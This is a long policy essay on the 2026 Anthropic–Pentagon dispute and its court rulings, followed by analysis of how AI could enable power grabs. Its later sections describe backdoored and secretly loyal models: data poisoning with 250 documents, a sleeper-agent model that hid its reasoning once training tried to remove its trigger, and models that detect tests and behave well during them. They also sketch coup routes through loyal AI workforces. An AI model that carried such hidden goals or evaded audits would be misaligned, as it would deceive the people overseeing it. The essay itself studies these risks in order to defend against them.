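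Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, said Anthropic's leaders had told him at a December meeting that officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. A commander under attack might not have time to call. Michael also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor about Claude's role in an operation abroad. Media reports identified the operation as the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

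The first example is a serious objection to the exception procedure. The second is weaker, because Michael did not identify anything Anthropic had done to stop the operation, and Amodei had told the department before the sanctions that the company did not object to the operation. Both are better reasons to change suppliers than to punish one, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another vendor.

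Anthropic's best argument is that the law lags behind what AI makes possible. Amodei wrote to the department that AI changes surveillance "in ways that existing law was not written to address". It may be lawful to collect each small fact about a person's movements, purchases and friends. When lawmakers wrote the rules, no agency had enough analysts to combine such facts for everyone in the country. A capable model could combine them, and a contract for "all lawful uses" would allow it until Congress changed the law. The department's lawyers would usually be the first to decide what was lawful.

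He objected to autonomous weapons on different grounds, saying that Claude could not yet do the job reliably and that a mistake could be grave. As models improved, that objection would weaken and his objection to surveillance would grow stronger.

Anthropic's argument has weaknesses too. Nobody elected the company to fill gaps in the law, and it could abandon its limits at any time. It also had no way to check that officials were observing them. But a supplier that declines to sell something has much less power than a government that forbids it. The department could still buy from a competitor, and Congress could still write its own rules. Lin accepted that the department was free to choose its AI vendor, but objected to the broad measures it had taken against Anthropic.

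### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had relied on two supply chain laws, which Anthropic had to challenge in different courts. Lin, a Biden appointee, blocked the sanctions in her case in March and ruled against them in August. The D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, refused in April to suspend the other designation. It cited the war with Iran and a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In September it upheld that designation 2–1.

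| | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Measures at issue | Trump's ban, Hegseth's order to contractors, and a designation under a 2010 law | A designation under a 2018 law |
| Ruling | 27 August, for Anthropic | 25 September, for the department |
| Supply chain risk | Sabotage or subversion by an adversary | Manipulation of a product by "any person", whatever the motive |
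| Main cause of the sanctions | Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
| Fair procedure | Anthropic should have had a hearing first | A later chance to respond was enough |

Lin based her finding of retaliation largely on the officials' own words. In a memo dated 2 March justifying the designation, Michael wrote that the risk had grown as Anthropic behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Yet on 4 March he emailed Amodei about a draft contract and said "I think we are very close here". By April the government was discussing how to use Anthropic's new Mythos model, and the National Security Agency, part of the same department, had reportedly begun to deploy it. Lin thought that officials who truly feared sabotage would not have behaved this way.

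The D.C. Circuit's majority, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, accepted that Anthropic's intentions were noble but wrote that the 2018 law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude through training, so the department would keep depending on its choices even if the company could not alter a model already in use. The judges agreed that the company's advocacy of AI safety was protected speech but found that it had not caused the exclusion.

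That reasonably explains why the military might want a different supplier, but it is a very broad definition of a security threat, because every AI developer shapes its models through training. The government had conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Karen LeCraft Henderson, a George H. W. Bush appointee, dissented. According to Bot Mutiny, she thought the law did not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions that the government disliked, and warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same threat.

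Both rulings can stand because the laws define risk differently, and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. PBS News reported that after her March injunction, the administration took steps to let government employees and contractors continue using Claude. The D.C. Circuit's ruling still keeps Anthropic out of the department's supply chain, and in September the department said it had stopped using the company's products.

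On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would grant the request. He pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

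### Who took sides

The amicus briefs did not follow party lines. In April the D.C. Circuit received fifteen supporting Anthropic and one supporting the Pentagon, according to the docket published by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. The one supporting the Pentagon came from Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials.

Civil liberties groups of the left and right supported Anthropic. The ACLU (2026) and the Center for Democracy & Technology filed a joint brief. The libertarian Cato Institute, whose Jennifer Huddleston had testified against Biden's order, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation both joined the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) in California. The same groups also filed in Washington. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation (2026), a free-market group, also took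 Anthropic's side, as did Alan Rozenshtein, who had defended the "woke AI" order.

The signatories of one brief included Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in Trump's White House, and Saif Khan, who had advised Biden. Former civilian heads of the armed services filed another. In October a bipartisan group of 17 former officials supported a rehearing and warned that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors", as Vincent (2026) reported for the news site DefenseScoop.

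Other AI companies were in a more awkward position, because they could gain from Anthropic's exclusion but might be excluded next. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon soon after Hegseth's post. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief for Anthropic, but only in a personal capacity. Four technology trade associations also supported Anthropic, including the Software and Information Industry Association, which had strongly criticised Biden's order. CCIA, another of the four, argued in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling increased uncertainty for contractors.

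These groups chose to take part, and many had their own contracts or causes to protect, so the fifteen-to-one ratio does not measure opinion in general. The briefs also do not show how Congress viewed the dispute, because no sitting member of either party appears among those who filed them, although Hegseth had notified several committees of the designation.

### Where the party label came from

The subject of the dispute is the weakest explanation for the label. Anthropic's two restrictions had been in force for about two years, during which the department praised Claude and expanded its use. Hegseth privately called the concerns "understandable" three days before he publicly denounced the company's ideology. Conservatives and libertarians who dislike government surveillance also readily supported Anthropic.

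Kat Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations wrote that OpenAI claimed its agreement with the department included all the safety terms Anthropic wanted, and more. If that was true, officials accepted the same limits from a company they did not call left-wing. But Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater". If he was right, the department had simply found a supplier that gave it what it wanted. OpenAI's agreement therefore suggests, but does not prove, that politics influenced the dispute with Anthropic.

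Anthropic's reputation explains the words officials chose much better than it explains why they used them against a supplier the military valued. Sacks had accused the company of promoting "Woke AI" four months earlier, and Hegseth's reference to effective altruism repeated a familiar complaint about its origins. But officials already knew about the company's politics when they signed the $200 million agreement.

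The contract negotiations best explain the timing of the sanctions. Hegseth made the supply chain threat only after the disagreement had become public, and Trump's post came the day after Amodei's refusal. Lin described the private emails as respectful throughout. The two courts disagreed about whether Anthropic's criticism or its refusal caused the sanctions, but both traced them to the contract dispute rather than to the company's older political ties.

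Bargaining alone would not have required partisan language, however. In Trump's order of July 2025, "woke" had meant DEI in a model's answers. Hegseth began to use the word more broadly in January 2026, when he criticised "woke AI" and said the department would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars". By February, Trump was applying it to Anthropic, which had refused to help with mass surveillance, a subject the order did not mention.

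The evidence therefore suggests that a contract dispute set off the attack, and that officials drew on Anthropic's reputation when they called the company left-wing. No company on good terms with Trump is known to have publicly refused the same two uses, so it is hard to tell whether officials would have called any company left-wing for refusing, or only one that they already saw that way.

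## What the record means for work against AI-enabled authoritarianism

Anthropic tried to use contract terms to limit what a government could do with AI. A small group of researchers works on the wider problem of stopping anyone, whether an official, an executive or a general, from using AI to seize or entrench power. Their work differs from testing models for dangerous abilities, but it shares some methods and people with that testing. Politicians who distrust AI safety might therefore come to distrust this work too.

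### How AI could help someone seize power

Projects on a huge scale, including taking over a country, have so far needed a great many people. The Manhattan Project, for example, employed 130,000 at its peak. *Extreme power concentration*, a career-advice profile from 80,000 Hours, uses this example to explain why AI could change politics, since a small group with enough AI workers might no longer need so many people to help.

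Soldiers and officials can act as a check on their leaders by refusing unlawful orders. Forethought, a research organisation, gives the example of South Korea in 2024, when several military commanders refused orders during a constitutional crisis. An AI system trained only to follow instructions would have obeyed. For that reason, Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* concentrates on soldiers, spies and police. Lawfare has published a similar argument about the civil service. Contractors already do much of the work once done by career officials, and AI could replace more of the people who might recognise and resist an unlawful order.

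Forethought's 2025 paper on AI-enabled coups identified three main dangers: AI workforces loyal to a leader personally, models with secret loyalties, and exclusive access to the most powerful systems. 80,000 Hours adds that a group far ahead in hacking might take over another force's military AI. It also describes slower routes that need no coup. If AI companies paid most of a country's taxes, its government would have less reason to care whether citizens prospered. People who relied on AI advisers that subtly favoured the companies behind them might not notice that they were losing influence.

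A model with a secret loyalty would advance one person's or group's interests whenever it had the chance, and conceal this. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, distinguishes secret loyalties from two simpler kinds of tampering. An attacker can give a model a general political slant, which ordinary tests should reveal, or plant a backdoor that makes it misbehave only when it meets a trigger, such as a particular phrase. Unlike a backdoored model, a model with a secret loyalty would not need a trigger. Banerjee and Aarne thought models were not yet capable of secret loyalty but might be soon.

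Backdoors are already practical. Banerjee and Aarne cite research by Anthropic in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of very different sizes. *Conflict of Interest*, by Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman, describes a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained models to write normal code when told the year was 2023 and code with security flaws when told it was 2024. Simple attempts to remove the trigger failed and led the models to hide their reasoning. In another experiment, auditors needed a model's weights and training data to find a goal that researchers had planted in it.

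80,000 Hours admits that some of its scenarios are speculative. It also takes seriously an objection many people in AI safety would recognise, that concentrated power might reduce other dangers. A developer without competitors would have less reason to cut corners, and fewer people could obtain a model that helps to make biological weapons. 80,000 Hours replies that competing to become the sole developer could make everyone more reckless, and it leaves open whether concentration would reduce these dangers overall.

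The two kinds of work often overlap, since an audit that finds a planted loyalty might also find an unintended goal. But success in one does not guarantee success in the other. Forethought points out that "even a perfectly aligned AI" would be catastrophic if it loyally served someone staging a coup.

### Who would have to act

As of September 2025, 80,000 Hours knew of a few dozen people working on the problem and one public grant programme, worth $4 million. These people do not all support the same measures, and the proposals depend on Washington to very different degrees:

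| Proposal | Purpose | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Law-following AI | Make government models refuse instructions to break the law | Congress or agencies, though researchers can settle the details first |
| Limits on autonomous weapons | Require several people to authorise force, and cap how much one person can command | Congress or the Pentagon |
| Logs of government AI use | Keep records that Congress and the courts can check | Congress |
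| Stronger auditors and whistleblower protection | Let outsiders learn about abuses in classified work | Congress |
| Model specifications | Rule out helping to overthrow a civilian government | AI developers |
| Audits for secret loyalties | Find hidden goals in commercial models | Outside researchers, with developers' help for the deeper tests |
| A public tracker of government AI | Collect orders, contracts and released records | Private groups, though agencies hold most of the records |
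| Pledges by AI company employees | Refuse to work on certain uses | Employees |
| Privacy tools | Make it harder to watch and target citizens | Private developers |

People can start on the lower half of this list without government approval. Forethought considers such work very practical but doubts how much difference it would make, especially in classified fields. Companies cannot easily monitor classified uses either, because government contracts often forbid them to retain data. The only rule specific to autonomous weapons is a Pentagon directive, which officials could withdraw at any time. People who want to prevent a military coup therefore cannot avoid federal politics altogether.

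Law-following AI is a good example of work that researchers can do before Congress is ready to act. Few people would object to the principle that a model used by the police should obey the law, but someone has to decide which laws count and how clearly illegal an instruction must be before the model refuses it. A model that refuses too readily will be useless in an emergency, while one that accepts whatever an agency's lawyers say will add little protection.

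### What party coding could cost

Federal officials have shut people out because of their associations, as when the White House removed Collin Burns from CAISI over his ties to Anthropic. Researchers who share funders or former employers with Anthropic have some reason to fear similar treatment. The idea that they would be shut out for studying power grabs is only conjecture, because Burns's removal arose from a quarrel with one company, and CAISI itself survived.

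A second risk is that officials would discount warnings that seem aimed at one politician. *The AI Dangers of a Second Trump Presidency* (Nelson and Fields-Meyer, 2024) appeared a week after the Republican convention nominated Trump, and both writers had advised Biden and Harris. Trump's supporters could reject the article without considering its claims about AI.

There is better evidence that Trump's officials discounted warnings about AI in general, and then changed their minds. Tina Nguyen of The Verge, quoted in The Week, gave three reasons for the change in spring 2026. The hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had "spooked the national security apparatus", other countries had begun writing their own rules, and David Sacks had lost his post as AI adviser in March. If she is right, a demonstration and a change of staff achieved more than argument had. People worried about coups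 cannot offer a comparable demonstration, because although they can plant a hidden goal in a laboratory model, they cannot show that a particular official would do the same.

Dependence on one party's donors is a more speculative danger. Gage reports that Anthropic gave $40 million to the non-profit arm of the Public First network, which backed candidates from both parties in 2026. The Democrats it backed won and the Republicans mostly lost, so the network unintentionally ended up with allies mainly in one party. Two other groups that favour regulation, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, relied on AI workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors. But this was campaign money, and there is no sign that party donors pay for research on power grabs or have influenced its conclusions. Reliance on one company may be the more immediate problem, since a Republican would have little trust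 in a report on military AI funded by people at Anthropic.

Some programmes end when a new administration takes office, as Biden's reporting duty and NIST's work on fairness and synthetic content did. Political coding was only part of the reason, and its influence is clearer in NIST's deletions than in the end of the reporting duty.

Some of Trump's allies now also worry that political turnover could threaten programmes they like. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (March 2026) asked Congress to increase funding for CAISI, an office the Biden administration had created, and to protect its mission "against political turnover". This suggests that a statute and supporters in both parties would protect work against power grabs better than a carefully chosen name would.

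### Calling it security

Banerjee and Aarne's report, for example, restates the danger in the language of security. They call their subject "AI integrity", after the information security term for keeping data and systems free from tampering. In their opening scenario, set in 2028, Chinese intelligence poisons the training data of an American coding model, which then puts subtle flaws into software used by banks, defence contractors and government agencies.

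They recommend that intelligence agencies test AI companies' defences by attacking them, and that NIST write voluntary guidance. They also want the Department of Homeland Security to set up a centre for sharing threat information, and government research agencies to fund better detection. Nothing in this list would sound partisan to a Republican official. The approach is also honest, if incomplete, because a foreign spy might plant a secret loyalty, and a method that finds one could also find a loyalty to an American.

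But security agencies mostly look for enemies of the state, and a person who uses AI to seize power may already be running the state. Banerjee and Aarne's main categories of attacker are nation-states, insiders, misaligned AI agents and terrorists. A president's aide who planted a hidden loyalty in an AI system could count as an insider, but many readers would take the word to mean a spy or a disgruntled engineer.

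Their definition of integrity has a more practical gap, because it covers only changes to a model that are "secret or unauthorized". If a president openly ordered the military to use models that obeyed him personally, the change would not be secret, and his officials would say he had authorised it. 80,000 Hours lists this kind of command structure as a route to a coup.

The recommendations also give most of the work to the executive branch. Dillingham and colleagues build on the report but object to this, because the officials who evaluate models would have "both the means and motive" to plant loyalties of their own. Changing the vocabulary can therefore change who does the work, and in this case it could assign the work to officials who might misuse it.

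Milder language can still make the danger clear. 80,000 Hours recommends "power concentration" over "power grabs" because "power grabs" is more provocative. It worries that alarming talk could give ambitious people ideas, or persuade them to seize power before someone else does. Listeners can understand the problem from the phrase "power concentration", but not from "security" unless the speaker adds whom the system must be secure from. An advocate who adds "including the president" will be more honest, but will lose much of the benefit of using a milder word.

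### Fears that both parties have

In early 2026, people on the right and left described the government's power over AI companies in similar ways. The Ringer's *American Democracy as We Know It Might Not Survive This Technology* (2026) reports that Dean Ball, who had advised Trump's White House on AI, considered the sanctions on Anthropic an almost tyrannical attack on private property. The same month, *Trump's Latest AI Contract Clause Scraps Crucial Safeguards* (2026), in the socialist magazine Jacobin, attacked a draft contract clause that would have made companies supply AI "for any lawful government purpose". Both feared a government that could dictate terms to any supplier, though Ball was defending property and Jacobin safeguards. Vance had also promised in his Paris speech that nobody would turn American AI into a tool for censorship.

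Ball tried to turn bipartisan agreement into policy with Ben Buchanan, Biden's former AI adviser, in a joint appeal published in the New York Times on 4 May 2026. In the opening, reprinted in Foundation for American Innovation's *This Is What Should Unite the Right and the Left on A.I* (2026), they wrote that they came from different parties but agreed that AI posed "immediate risks to national security". They admitted that they "disagree on plenty", according to AI Law Wiki (2026), and urged both sides not to fight over catastrophic risk.

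They mainly asked for tighter controls on the chips China needs, age limits and parental controls to protect children, and compulsory audits of developers' safety claims. Independent experts would carry out the audits under government supervision.

The Dossier's *The Federal AI Moat*, an article in a newsletter hostile to regulation, called the bipartisan framing "the ultimate tell". It argued that large companies could easily afford audits that would crush a small competitor, and noted that Buchanan was an outside adviser to Anthropic, which the New York Times article had disclosed. The connection is a fair reason to examine the proposal carefully, but it does not show that the Times article was a "corporate memo", as the newsletter claimed. Congress could also exempt small developers, as California did in SB 53. Still, the reaction shows that having an author from each party is not enough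 to stop a critic from suspecting that a proposal serves a company's interests.

The appeal is also a poor test of whether the parties would cooperate against abuses by their own government. Ball and Buchanan wrote about competition with authoritarian powers abroad, and their three requests would restrict chip exports, children's access and AI developers, but not a president. The audits could even increase a president's influence, because his officials might supervise the auditors. 80,000 Hours warns in general terms that more government oversight can make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for officials to do so.

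For that reason, people with the same fears may not agree on a remedy. A Republican who fears censorship may want to keep officials away from AI companies, while a Democrat who fears the companies may want officials to inspect them. Most adults in both parties want the government to keep AI under human control, but the AP-NORC poll did not include a question about which people should have that control.

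Each party's concern about government power also depends on who is in government. *AI in the 2026 Midterm Elections* (Schneier on Security, 2025) gives the example of an April 2025 letter in which many Democrats in Congress asked OMB to halt the use of AI by Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency, but said they supported government AI that complied with existing law. The article treats this as a case of one party's actions determining the other's position. Republicans might write the same letter under a Democratic president, and Democrats might ignore it.

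### Relying on one party

An advocate could decide that consensus is too slow and work with whichever party is willing to act. The midterms made this more attractive. The morning after the election, Hashim (2026) wrote in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that Democrats might have 56 senators and as many as 261 representatives. Hashim predicted that Congress would pass a strong bill early in 2027, requiring the most powerful models to be tested and approved. With 56 Democrats, four Republican senators would be enough to overcome a filibuster, and Trump might sign a bill he would have rejected a year earlier.

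If Trump vetoed the bill, it would be much harder to pass, because overriding a veto takes two-thirds of the votes in each house, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. On Hashim's figures, Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives. A bill to limit the president's own use of AI is also the kind any president would have most reason to veto.

Democrats may not stay united either. In *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) expected the party to fracture because its winning candidates had so little in common. In a poll reported in *AISN #85* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), more voters cited government corruption and the cost of living than AI and data centres as important factors in their vote. Advocates might therefore do better to present the misuse of government AI as a form of corruption than to rely on voters'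 interest in AI.

Waiting for one party to win can also delay useful legislation. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reported that, before the midterms, House Democrats signalled they would oppose a federal AI bill called GAAIA, partly because they did not want to give Republicans a victory. The policy analyst Anton Leicht argued that the bill would at least have begun to build the federal capacity needed to govern AI. Republican leaders in the House were reportedly sceptical of the bill too.

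The main weakness of a partisan alliance is that a party has much less reason to restrain the executive once it wins the presidency than it had in opposition. If voters had come to see work against AI-enabled authoritarianism as Democratic by then, a Democratic president could stop supporting it while Republicans still distrusted it.

Helping with oversight carries less of this risk than helping to write permanent rules. Forethought expected a Congress controlled by the president's opponents to take more interest in how agencies use AI. A committee can hold hearings and demand documents without the president's signature, and anything it publishes stays public after the next election. Congress also has to pass defence and intelligence bills every year, which gives a majority leverage. But a rule about who controls military AI has to survive several presidents, so it needs supporters in both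 parties.

### A rule against secret loyalties

Dillingham and colleagues propose a rule of this kind. They wrote for the Foundation for American Innovation, a centre-right think tank where Ball works. Their example, the Biden administration's pressure on social media platforms, already angers many Republicans. They argue that officials have even more leverage over AI developers, who depend on them for contracts, chip export licences and security approvals. An official might not need to ask, because a developer could guess what would please him.

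The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* proposes an evaluator outside the executive branch. It suggests the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, or a new body with similar independence. The other version of the article suggests reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, which once advised Congress on science.

Suppose Congress added their idea to the annual defence bill in four clauses:

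1. No agency may use an AI model that anyone has trained or instructed to put the interests of a person, party, company or foreign government above the law.
2. A developer must tell the evaluator about any official's request to change how a model treats a particular person, party or company.
3. The evaluator answers to Congress and may examine a model's weights, training data and instructions.
4. The evaluator reports to the senior members of both parties at the same time and publishes whatever is not classified.

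An advocate could defend the same text to each party by describing what the other might do:

| | To a Republican | To a Democrat |
|---|---|---|
| Who might plant a loyalty | A future Democratic president, or a developer with progressive staff | Trump, or a developer that wants his favour |
| Reason to worry | Biden officials pressed platforms to remove posts | Trump's officials punished Anthropic after it refused their terms |
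| What the model might do | Overlook evidence against Democratic officials | Overlook evidence against Trump's officials |
| Why the evaluator must be independent | A Democratic administration would be judging itself | The Trump administration would be judging itself |

Only the examples change between Republican and Democratic audiences. If an advocate promised Republicans a ban on "woke AI" and Democrats a ban on helping Trump, both parties would notice the difference as soon as they read the bill.

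Republicans could also present the rule as an extension of Trump's own policy. The guidance on "woke AI" already lets agencies ask vendors how they trained a model and what changes third parties have made to it, as GovWin IQ's *White House Expands Stance on Federal AI Regulation* explains. Forethought wants to refine the order's truth-seeking and neutrality requirements and put them into law. But neutrality would not be enough, because a model could give balanced answers about gun control and still conceal an official's crimes.

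The first clause omits the word "secret" because, if Congress banned only hidden loyalties, a president could still openly order agencies to use models loyal to him. The words "above the law" are meant to allow ordinary obedience, since a military model must be able to carry out a president's lawful orders. They would not settle every case. A president might give an order whose legality no court had decided, and the model would need some rule for what to do until a court ruled.

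Testing would be harder than drafting. An evaluator could show a model the same evidence of fraud many times, changing only the official's name and party, and check whether the model reported it equally often. This might expose a crude loyalty but miss a subtle one. Suppose the loyalty affects one task in 10,000 and the evaluator tries 1,000 tasks chosen at random. The chance of seeing no sign of it is:

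(1 − 1/10,000)^1,000 ≈ 0.90

The evaluator would therefore miss it about nine times out of ten. They would need roughly 30,000 tasks for a 95% chance of encountering it once, and would still have to recognise it. A model that could detect tests might behave well in all of them.

This is why the evaluator needs the weights and training data. It also limits what private groups can do in the meantime. Dillingham and colleagues want independent researchers to begin auditing commercial models now, so that any later decision to exclude them would be conspicuous. That reason is sensible. But they also suggest that a developer could then tell officials that nobody could plant a loyalty without detection, which would be false if the auditors could only question the model.

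GAO could not enforce the ban by itself. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court ruled that Congress may not give executive powers to the head of GAO, because Congress can remove that official. GAO could report that a model had failed, but agencies or the courts would have to stop its use. Congress would also need to give the evaluator access to classified systems, which the Pentagon would probably resist.

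The timing would be difficult too, because the rule would restrict whoever was president when it took effect. Congress could delay it until the next president takes office on 20 January 2029, since neither party can be sure of winning that election. Republicans might find that easier to accept, but Democrats would have to leave Trump free of the rule for the rest of his term. As a compromise, the evaluator could start at once with the commercial models that congressional offices use, and gain access to the executive branch's classified systems in 2029.
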